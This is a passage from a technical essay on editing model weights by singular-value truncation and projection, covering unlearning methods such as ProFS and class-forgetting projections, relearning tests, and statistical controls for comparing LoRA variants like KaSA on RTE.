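| How the edit chooses components | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | +0.2 |
| By size of effect, gradual | −0.2 |
| By size of effect, with cutoffs | −0.5 |
| By direction of effect | −6.1 |

The random edit beat the unedited adapter in five of the eight cases, and no guided edit matched the random edit's average. The abstract's claim of consistent gains depends on choosing the best edit for each task after seeing the scores. Anyone who edits an adapter this way needs held-out examples to choose the edit, and a separate test, such as IFEval, for abilities those examples don't cover.

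## Removing knowledge selected in advance

The truncations described so far choose components by size, and their effect on a model's knowledge only becomes clear afterwards. Unlearning starts with a chosen target, such as toxic language or one class of images, and aims to remove it while leaving everything else intact. The singular values of the weights don't help with this, but the decomposition is still useful when applied to data about the target.

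### Why size cannot aim

A singular value measures how much a matrix scales inputs along one direction, not what that direction represents. Each singular component also helps encode many facts.

Take the matrix diag(3, 0.5) again. Suppose an unwanted topic arrives as the input c = (0.6, 0.8) and a topic worth keeping as (0.8, −0.6). The matrix turns them into (1.8, 0.4) and (2.4, −0.3). Deleting the smaller component leaves 98% of the first output's length, so the unwanted topic survives. Deleting the larger one removes most of both topics. A projection can separate them. The matrix

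W(I − ccᵀ)

returns zero for c and leaves the output for (0.8, −0.6) exactly as it was.

Large matrices have the same problem. If a topic's direction is unrelated to the singular directions of a square matrix, deleting the smallest 10% of the components removes about 10% of the direction's squared length, and the same is true of every other topic whose direction is unrelated to the singular directions.

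A projection can remove unwanted directions from either the input or the output of a layer with weight matrix W. If P is the sum of vvᵀ over a set of perpendicular unit vectors v in those directions, W(I − P) removes them from the input and (I − P)W removes them from the output. The hard part is finding the directions, which requires examples.

### ProFS and toxic language

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, introduce ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), which edits the MLP output matrices in the later layers of a language model. It needs pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not. The non-toxic ones come from Wikipedia articles, and a text generator steered towards toxicity supplied their partners. For each edited layer, ProFS then works as follows:

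1. Run both sentences through the model and subtract the non-toxic sentence's vector from the toxic one's, so that most of what the two share cancels out.
2. Remove from each difference the part that lies along the average non-toxic vector.
3. Decompose the matrix of differences and take the k directions with the largest singular values as the toxic directions.
4. Project these directions out of the layer's MLP output matrix.

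Uppaal and colleagues interpreted each direction by listing the vocabulary tokens closest to it. In GPT-2, the top direction matched swear words, and the second matched milder insults along with "really" and "kinda". The third and fourth matched disclaimers and words about nations and empires. They estimated k with ScreeNOT and then chose the final value by cross-validation, settling on 2 for GPT-2 medium and 10 for models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

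They measured toxicity by giving the models prompts known to provoke it and scoring the continuations with a classifier. The baseline is DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to favor preferred responses over rejected ones.

| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| DPO, 2,000 pairs | 36.4 | 29.9 |
| ProFS, 500 pairs | 26.8 | 32.5 |
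| ProFS without step 2 | 9.9 | 94.9 |

The last row has the lowest toxicity because the edit broke the model, which then wrote gibberish. The average vector represents commas and words such as "the", which all text needs. Even the full method raised the loss by about 0.09 per token, although it removed only two of 1,024 output directions in each edited layer. DPO barely raised it, so the two methods should also be compared at equal perplexity, for example by weakening the ProFS edit. In four larger models, ProFS changed average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by less than 0.7 points.

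The link to DPO comes from a simplified model with a single weight matrix. There, DPO's first training step is proportional to

Σᵢ (wᵢ⁺xᵢ⁺ᵀ − wᵢ⁻xᵢ⁻ᵀ),

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the vectors for the two sentences of a pair and w⁺ and w⁻ are the output vectors of the tokens that follow them. Uppaal and colleagues assume that each x is a sum of common-word content, context and random noise, and that x⁺ also has a toxic part. DPO's step then contains the toxic directions mixed with everything else, and only averaging over many pairs reduces the noise. Decomposing the differences picks out the shared directions with less data. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO only reached 47.4%.

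This is why they call ProFS a denoised version of one DPO step. The noise here is error in estimating a direction, so the result doesn't support the view that minor components are noise.

ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels of half the pairs, ProFS still reduced toxicity to 28.2%, while DPO increased it to 51.4%. This is because a difference d enters the decomposition only through ddᵀ, which is the same for −d. For the same reason, ProFS has almost no information about which side of a pair is unwanted. It removes whatever distinguishes the two sets, and here one set is encyclopedia prose. The tokens "really" and "kinda" suggest that it removed some harmless informal English too. The perplexity test would probably not detect this, because it also uses Wikipedia text.

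### Forgetting a class of images

In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) project on the input side to make an image classifier forget one class. They run a few images of the unwanted class through the network, collect the inputs to each layer, and decompose them. They do the same with images of the classes to keep.

Each direction gets a weight between 0 and 1. If e is the direction's share of the energy in those inputs, the weight is

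λ = αe / ((α − 1)e + 1),

where a larger α pushes all the weights towards 1. Adding up λuuᵀ over the directions u gives a matrix P_f for the class to forget and P_r for the classes to retain. The edited layer is

W′ = W(I − (I − P_r)P_f).

The factor I − P_r protects directions that hold much of the energy of the retained classes' inputs. For the cat class in one small network, the best settings were α = 3 for forgetting and α = 100 for retaining. With these settings, the edit removes 68% of a direction that holds half the energy of the cat inputs and 0.1% of the energy of the other classes' inputs, but only 0.7% if the direction holds half the energy of both.

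Kodge and colleagues try a grid of values for the two α's and keep the pair with the highest score on labelled images, where the score is accuracy on the retained classes times the error rate on the forgotten one. On ImageNet, they made a vision transformer forget ten classes, one at a time, using about 1,500 images for each. Average accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 80.6% to 0.2%, and accuracy on the other 999 fell from 80.0% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the retained classes fell further for a smaller network on CIFAR-100, from 76.6% to 73.6%.

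A rival method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), shrinks the weights that matter most to the forgotten class. Its accuracy on the retained ImageNet classes was 79.9% with 9,990 images from those classes, but only 55.0% with 999. The projection's main advantage is therefore that it needs few examples.

Low accuracy on a forgotten class is easy to achieve, though. Kodge and colleagues point out that a large negative bias on the class's output score would do it and leave the information in the weights. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes a baseline of this kind, which only prevents the model from choosing the forgotten classes. Across 24 combinations of network, dataset and number of classes, the baseline scored zero on the forgotten classes and slightly above the original model on the rest, so it would be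 a nearly perfect unlearning method if judged by accuracy alone.

Their own method, DAMP, takes the average activation of the forgotten class at each layer, subtracts the part that the retained classes' averages can explain, and projects out the remainder, more strongly in later layers. Accuracy on the retained classes usually falls only slightly, but it fell from 54.8% to 34.7% when DAMP removed 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet from a five-layer network. A larger network, ResNet-18, lost only 1.2 points on the same task.

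Removing one concept unavoidably does some damage to others that share its input directions, because a linear layer responds to a given direction in the same way for every concept. *AI Engram* (2026) splits a weight matrix into one part per concept, in proportion to how much each concept's inputs vary along each direction, and subtracts the unwanted part. If the unwanted concept has a variance of 9 along some direction and all the others together have a variance of 1, the edit reduces the layer's response along that direction to a tenth of its original size for every concept.

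### Large or small gradient directions

Two newer methods decompose gradients instead of activations, and they make opposite choices about which directions to use. Sendera, Struski and colleagues (2025), in *SEMU*, decompose the gradient of the loss on the data to be forgotten and keep its largest directions, up to a chosen energy share. They then train a small matrix R in

W + URVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are those directions and R starts at zero. This has the same form as the update in CERSA, but the directions come from the gradient. SEMU needs none of the retained data. It forgot a class of CIFAR-10 images by changing less than 1% of the weights, and it also works on image generators, with some loss of image quality.

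SEMU did badly at forgetting randomly chosen images, which have no shared topic to set them apart. A network retrained without a random 10% of CIFAR-100 misclassified 26.5% of the missing images. After SEMU, the network misclassified only 2.5% of them, so it still behaved like a network trained on them. Sendera and colleagues emphasize that SEMU's test accuracy almost exactly matches the retrained network's, but an edit that changes very little can easily achieve that.

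Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that edits should avoid the largest directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 largest directions of the activations on text about hazardous biology also carried 36% of the variance on the comparison text. They corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus", while more specific content was in the smaller directions. RepSelect therefore damps the 512 largest directions of the forgetting gradient before updating the weights. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within 1 to 2% of the original model's. These are directions of activations and gradients, so the results are not evidence that minor components of the weights hold specialized facts.

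### Deleted or only harder to elicit

A model can store knowledge that it fails to produce. For example, LASER's truncation brought out rare facts that the model had not produced before. A relearning test can help check whether an edit removed knowledge or only suppressed it, by fine-tuning the edited model briefly and measuring how much of the knowledge returns.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an extreme case. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted data, lowered the language model Yi-6B's score from 78.9 to 0. Clever prompts and rounding the weights to four bits recovered nothing, but fine-tuning brought the score back to 78.2. Failing to recover knowledge with prompts is therefore weak evidence that it was deleted.

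Recovering removed knowledge by fine-tuning on the forgotten examples doesn't prove that the model still had it, because the fine-tuning also teaches those examples. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, point out that a model can use general-purpose features to learn a class anew from labelled examples. They instead use artificial inputs to recover the class, and compare each edited model with one retrained from scratch without the class. Several removal methods left the class recoverable, but only some of them left it more recoverable than in the retrained model.

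Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran a similar comparison with real images in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until the networks recognized at least 90% of that class's test images.

| Method | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
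| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

After SSD and POUR-D, the class came back sooner than in the retrained networks and with less damage to the other classes, which suggests that some knowledge of it had remained. SCRUB's fast recovery means little, since the network forgot everything else in the process. These estimates are rough because each method had only three runs.

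POUR-D is the most relevant method here because it belongs to a family of projection methods. *POUR* (2025) projects one class direction out of a network's final features and proves, under idealized assumptions, that the result is equivalent to retraining. The simpler version, POUR-P, leaves the layers that produce those features unchanged. Yong and colleagues compared POUR-P's features with those of ten retrained networks. POUR-P's features fell outside the normal range on four of six measures, and the other two measures were inconclusive. The proof evidently does not fully apply to trained networks.

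The outcome also depends on the data. In *UNO* (2025), image generators trained on handwritten digits produced less of the forgotten class after relearning than a retrained model did, while those trained on celebrity faces produced more.

Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned edited language models on related text, then tested them on held-out questions. After this relearning, RepSelect had lowered the probability of unwanted answers, relative to the original model, 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. Relearning raised the probability of hazardous facts by less than that of harmful tendencies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of hazardous biology answers rose from 0.017 to 0.033, while that of harmful responses about animal abuse rose from 0.128 to 0.178. In Qwen3.5 9B, the probability of the animal abuse responses doubled, from 0.090 to 0.183.

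Sondej and colleagues attribute the weakness of other methods to overlap between their edits and fine-tuning updates. Within the directions they analyzed, about a third of a fine-tuning update and a similar share of the other methods' edits fell along the 50 largest directions, compared with only 6% of RepSelect's edit. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports something similar in small networks, where even fine-tuning on unrelated data moved the weights back along the path of the erasure. Many edits are also shallow. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), unlearning hardly changed the activations in the first two-thirds of the layers.

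ProFS is open to the same doubt. It edits only the later MLP output matrices, so attention and the earlier layers can still represent toxic content. Toxicity is also a tendency, and RepSelect had more trouble keeping tendencies out. Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity straight after the edit, so their scores show that toxic language became harder to elicit, not that the model lost the ability to produce it.

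## Testing whether truncation helped

To show that deleting minor components improved a fine-tuned model, a study must compare it with a model that kept them and was trained the same way. KaSA's ablation includes this comparison for plain LoRA but not for the full method. Even with this comparison, a better score could come from changing the weights at all rather than from removing those particular components. A fair test therefore fine-tunes the model from four starting points.

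### Four starting points

1. No truncation: the pretrained matrix W stays as it is.
2. Minor removal: W loses its r smallest components.
3. Random removal: W loses r components drawn at random from all of them.
4. Random perturbation: W keeps all its components but receives a random change as large as the one in minor removal.

Everything else stays the same, including the adapter, the data and the number of training steps, so for KaSA the untruncated run also uses the three-factor update and both penalties.

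Random removal is a weak control when the cut is small, because a component drawn at random is usually much larger than the smallest ones. In a random 768 × 768 matrix, eight components drawn at random hold about 1% of the energy, more than ten thousand times as much as the eight smallest. Removing the smallest components should easily beat random removal, but this would show only that small components are safer to delete than average ones. Random removal is a stronger control for deeper cuts. When Xu removed 5 to 20% of the unembedding's rank, removing random subspaces did less harm than removing the smallest components.

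The random perturbation should match the cut in size and rank. If minor removal deletes the terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the perturbed run subtracts

σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + σᵣpᵣqᵣᵀ,

where σ₁ to σᵣ are the r deleted singular values, and the p's and the q's are two sets of random perpendicular unit vectors. Both changes then have the same rank, Frobenius norm and spectral norm, and differ only in their directions.

This control matters because random noise can improve fine-tuning by itself. *NoisyTune* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added uniform noise to each pretrained matrix before fine-tuning, scaled to the standard deviation of the matrix's weights. It reports consistent gains on GLUE, the benchmark behind much of KaSA's evidence, and on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. *Controlled Randomness Improves the Performance of Transformer Models* (Deußer, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) added noise during fine-tuning and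 improved results on both of its tasks, text summarization and the extraction of names and relations. Both papers used older models, and the noise may have been much larger than KaSA's cut. Still, if a random change helps as much as the cut, the gain doesn't depend on what the minor components contain.

| Result on the task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Minor removal beats the other three | Deleting these particular components helps |
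| Minor removal and random perturbation both beat no truncation | Any small disturbance helps |
| Minor removal equals no truncation and beats random removal | The minor components are dispensable for this task, but deleting them is no improvement |
| All four are equal | The changes are too small to matter, or training makes up for them |
| No truncation beats minor removal | The cut removed something useful |

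Each run that uses randomly chosen components should be repeated with several draws, since a single draw may include or leave out an important component by chance. For a cut as small as KaSA's, the frozen weights should also stay in 32-bit precision, because rounding them to bfloat16 would change the matrix by about as much as the cut does.

### Why each run needs its own learning rate

The four starting points may train best at different learning rates, so comparing them at one shared rate can favor any of them. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They then compared LoRA with nine variants, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems, as average accuracy over three runs.

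| Learning rate | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5 | 20.0 | 20.7 |

PiSSA beats LoRA by 3.1 points when both use a learning rate of 0.0002, but loses by 4.3 when both use 0.0011, so a paper that tested only one rate could report either result. With each method at its best rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.8.

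The methods also performed similarly on other models. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten peaked within 0.84 points of one another. On Gemma-3-1B and two Llama 2 models, Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with four of the variants and found gaps of 0.4 to 1.8 points between best and worst. For comparison, they cite an original claim that PiSSA improved results on GSM8K by about 10%. The small differences also depended on the adapter rank. On mathematics, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.7 points at ranks of 32 and below, and led by 0.2 to 0.3 points at ranks of 128 and 256.

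PiSSA takes larger first steps, so it needs a lower learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that the curvature of the loss at the start of training was about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA, and that PiSSA's best learning rate was ten times lower.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, after more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% at the lowest learning rate, compared with 52.8% for LoRA. But LoRA scored 75.51% at its best learning rate, and the highest score from any variant was 75.59%, a difference of one problem out of GSM8K's 1,319.

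Other shared settings can distort a comparison. When He and colleagues turned on dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter's input during training, most methods' scores hardly changed, but LoRA-GA's fell from 72.0% to 51.3%. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) reports that changing the batch size alone can shift accuracy by more than ten points. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, while LoRA at its own best batch size beat both on mathematics. A fixed learning rate could explain the crossover between PiSSA and MiLoRA, because larger batches need higher rates and PiSSA works better at lower ones. Lee and colleagues found that after tuning the learning rate, PiSSA peaked at about 20.6% with batches of 16, 64 or 128. If there is only enough computing time to tune one setting, it should be the learning rate.

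Some advantages remain after tuning. On GLUE with RoBERTa-base, RaSA, a variant whose layers share part of their adapters, averaged 81.4 against 79.7 for LoRA, and He and colleagues found no other variant clearly ahead. They used one random seed and reported the best of ten epochs on the test data, so the exact size of that lead is uncertain. MiCA also stayed ahead of LoRA when Rüdiger and Raschka tuned the rank, learning rate and number of epochs separately for each method. Llama 2 7B correctly answered 61.3% of 300 questions about new blog posts when trained with MiCA and 58.3% when trained with LoRA, averaged over eight runs. However, they chose the settings using those same 300 questions.

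None of this tests truncation directly. Neither large comparison lists settings for KaSA, and Lee and colleagues left out models of RoBERTa's type. But a poorly matched learning rate can produce gaps as large as KaSA's reported leads over LoRA, which range from about 1 point on GLUE to nearly 4 on commonsense reasoning. Each run in the four-run test should therefore try the same set of learning rates. If the best one is at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow.

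### Choosing the truncation count on separate data

The number of deleted components also needs tuning, and the questions used to tune it can't also be used for the final score. Wang and colleagues tried eight truncation counts for KaSA. If the count made no difference and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of eight would still beat the average by about 2.1 points. LASER's search avoids this problem by choosing the truncation on 20% of the examples and scoring it on the rest.

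For RTE, the task of judging whether one text implies another, one could set aside 500 of the roughly 2,500 training examples to choose the truncation count, learning rate, penalties and stopping epoch. One would then use the 277 validation examples only once, at the end. Both random controls should use the truncation count chosen for minor removal.

Trying six learning rates for each of the four starting points, then running each one's best rate five more times, takes 4 × (6 + 5) = 44 runs, plus those needed to choose the count. For a small model, 44 runs of 100 epochs should fit within a day. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on CoLA in about 11 seconds per epoch on one consumer graphics card, and RTE has less than a third as many examples.

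### KaSA's lead on RTE

In their comparison of adapter ranks, Wang and colleagues report RTE scores of 81.59 for KaSA and 78.70 for LoRA at rank 8. This means KaSA answered eight more of the 277 examples correctly than LoRA did (226 versus 218).

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near 0.8 and n = 277, it is about 2.4 points. If each model had answered its own random set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, so a lead of 2.9 points would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

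But both models answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive test. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and gives the probability that chance alone would split them at least this unevenly. The published scores show a difference of eight correct answers, but not how many questions only one model got right.

| Disagreements | Only KaSA right | Only LoRA right | p-value |
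|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 88 | 48 | 40 | 0.46 |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated. KaSA's lead passes the usual 5% threshold only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most twelve questions. LoRA would then have to miss at least 49 of the 51 questions KaSA missed, which seems unlikely for two separately trained models. Comparing their saved predictions would quickly settle this.

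Even a clear result would apply only to the two trained models being compared. Training again with the same method gives a different model, sometimes a very different one. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) reports two runs of LoRA on RTE with BERT-base, both with random seed 42, that scored 61.0% and 54.5%, a gap of 18 questions. BERT-base does poorly on this task, and other settings may have differed between the runs, but the gap is more than twice KaSA's lead. In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024), the spread between runs of a method that adds noise to the weights ranged from 0.1 points in one setting to almost 16 in another. A spread that large usually means that some runs failed outright.

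Wang and colleagues used five seeds for their main GLUE results. Their text describes the scores as medians, but the table's caption describes them as averages. The RTE scores in the comparison of ranks look like medians or single runs, because 31 of the 32 correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 277, and an average of five runs usually would not. The median and the average can differ widely when a run fails. For example, scores of 82, 81, 81, 80 and 53 have a median of 81 and an average of 75.4, so it is best to publish all five.

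If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, and each method gets n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s√(2/n).

With s at 1.5 points and five runs each, the standard error of the lead is about 0.95 points. Luck in training could easily produce a lead of one point but would be unlikely to produce one of 2.9. More runs would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 277 questions. To account for both sources of chance, one can repeatedly resample the questions and the runs with replacement and measure how much the lead varies. GLUE also has a test set of about 3,000 RTE examples with hidden labels, on which the standard error of one score would be about 0.7 points.

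KaSA beat LoRA on RTE at all eight adapter ranks, by 2.5 to 5.8 points, which is somewhat better evidence that its lead is real. Chance variation in training is unlikely to favor the same method eight times. But a difference in tuning could favor one method every time, and all eight comparisons use the same 277 questions. MiLoRA, which deletes nothing, scored 80.51 at rank 8, three questions behind KaSA, and beat KaSA at ranks 2 and 4. So even if KaSA's lead over LoRA on this task is real, truncation may contribute little to it.

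### What to measure

Task accuracy alone can't show what the cut cost. Five measurements are worth making, and each has a blind spot.

| Measurement | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | A switch to one constant answer, or equal numbers of questions gained and lost |
| Perplexity on general text | Loss of rare facts, or severe damage to a few documents |
| Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks | Loss of knowledge they don't cover, or of the ability to write long answers if they are multiple-choice |
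| Accuracy grouped by how common each fact is | Whether a missing fact is gone or only harder to recall |
| Change in the layer's outputs on real inputs | Whether the change affects the model's predictions |

All five tests should come directly after truncation, before any training can repair the damage. The first four should be repeated after fine-tuning and compared with the results of the same fine-tuning without truncation, because fine-tuning itself causes forgetting. For example, LoRA training on commonsense reasoning raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on a collection of books from 6.6 to 11.4. If a truncated model ended the same training at 11.6, truncation would account for only 0.2 of the increase.

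The change in outputs is the cheapest measurement and a good place to start. For a matrix W and its truncated version Ŵ, run a few hundred typical texts through the model, collect the inputs x to the layer, and compute

√( Σ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² / Σ‖Wx‖² ).

A result of exactly zero means the code deleted nothing. If the result is about 0.001, the cut changes the outputs by roughly as much as rounding would, so a gain of several points probably has another cause. But a small value doesn't prove the cut is safe, as Xu's results for the unembedding show. One should also compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after the cut, and look at the worst-affected tenth of documents as well as the average.

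Grouping facts by frequency requires many questions and a model whose training data is public. With 200 facts in a group and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, and reducing it to one point takes 2,500 facts. Counting facts gained and lost separately is more informative than comparing two averages.

### Signs that the cut is too deep

- Before any training, perplexity on ordinary text jumps, or the model repeats common words or writes gibberish.
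- On a task with fixed labels, accuracy lands exactly where one constant answer would put it.
- Training starts from a much higher loss than in the untruncated run, and the truncated model needs more steps to catch up.
- Raising the adapter rank helps the truncated model more than the untruncated one.
- Accuracy on the fine-tuning task recovers, but perplexity, unrelated benchmarks or rare facts stay worse than in the untruncated run.
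- Scores fall as the number of deleted components rises, as KaSA's did between 8 and 128.

Several of these signs appear when the adapter has to spend part of its capacity on rebuilding what the cut removed. This can be measured directly. Let R = W − Ŵ be the deleted part and ΔW the update that training added. The restored share is

⟨ΔW, R⟩ / ‖R‖²,

where ⟨ΔW, R⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products. It equals 1 if training put back exactly what the cut removed, and 0 if the update has no overlap with it. When R is tiny, an ordinary update can overlap with it considerably by accident, so the same quantity should be computed for the untruncated run, using the same R. A clearly higher value in the truncated run means that the task, or the rest of the network, needed those components.

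The remedy is to delete fewer components and repeat the test. If the symptoms disappear only when so few components are deleted that the truncated model performs the same as the untruncated one, truncation does not help on that task.
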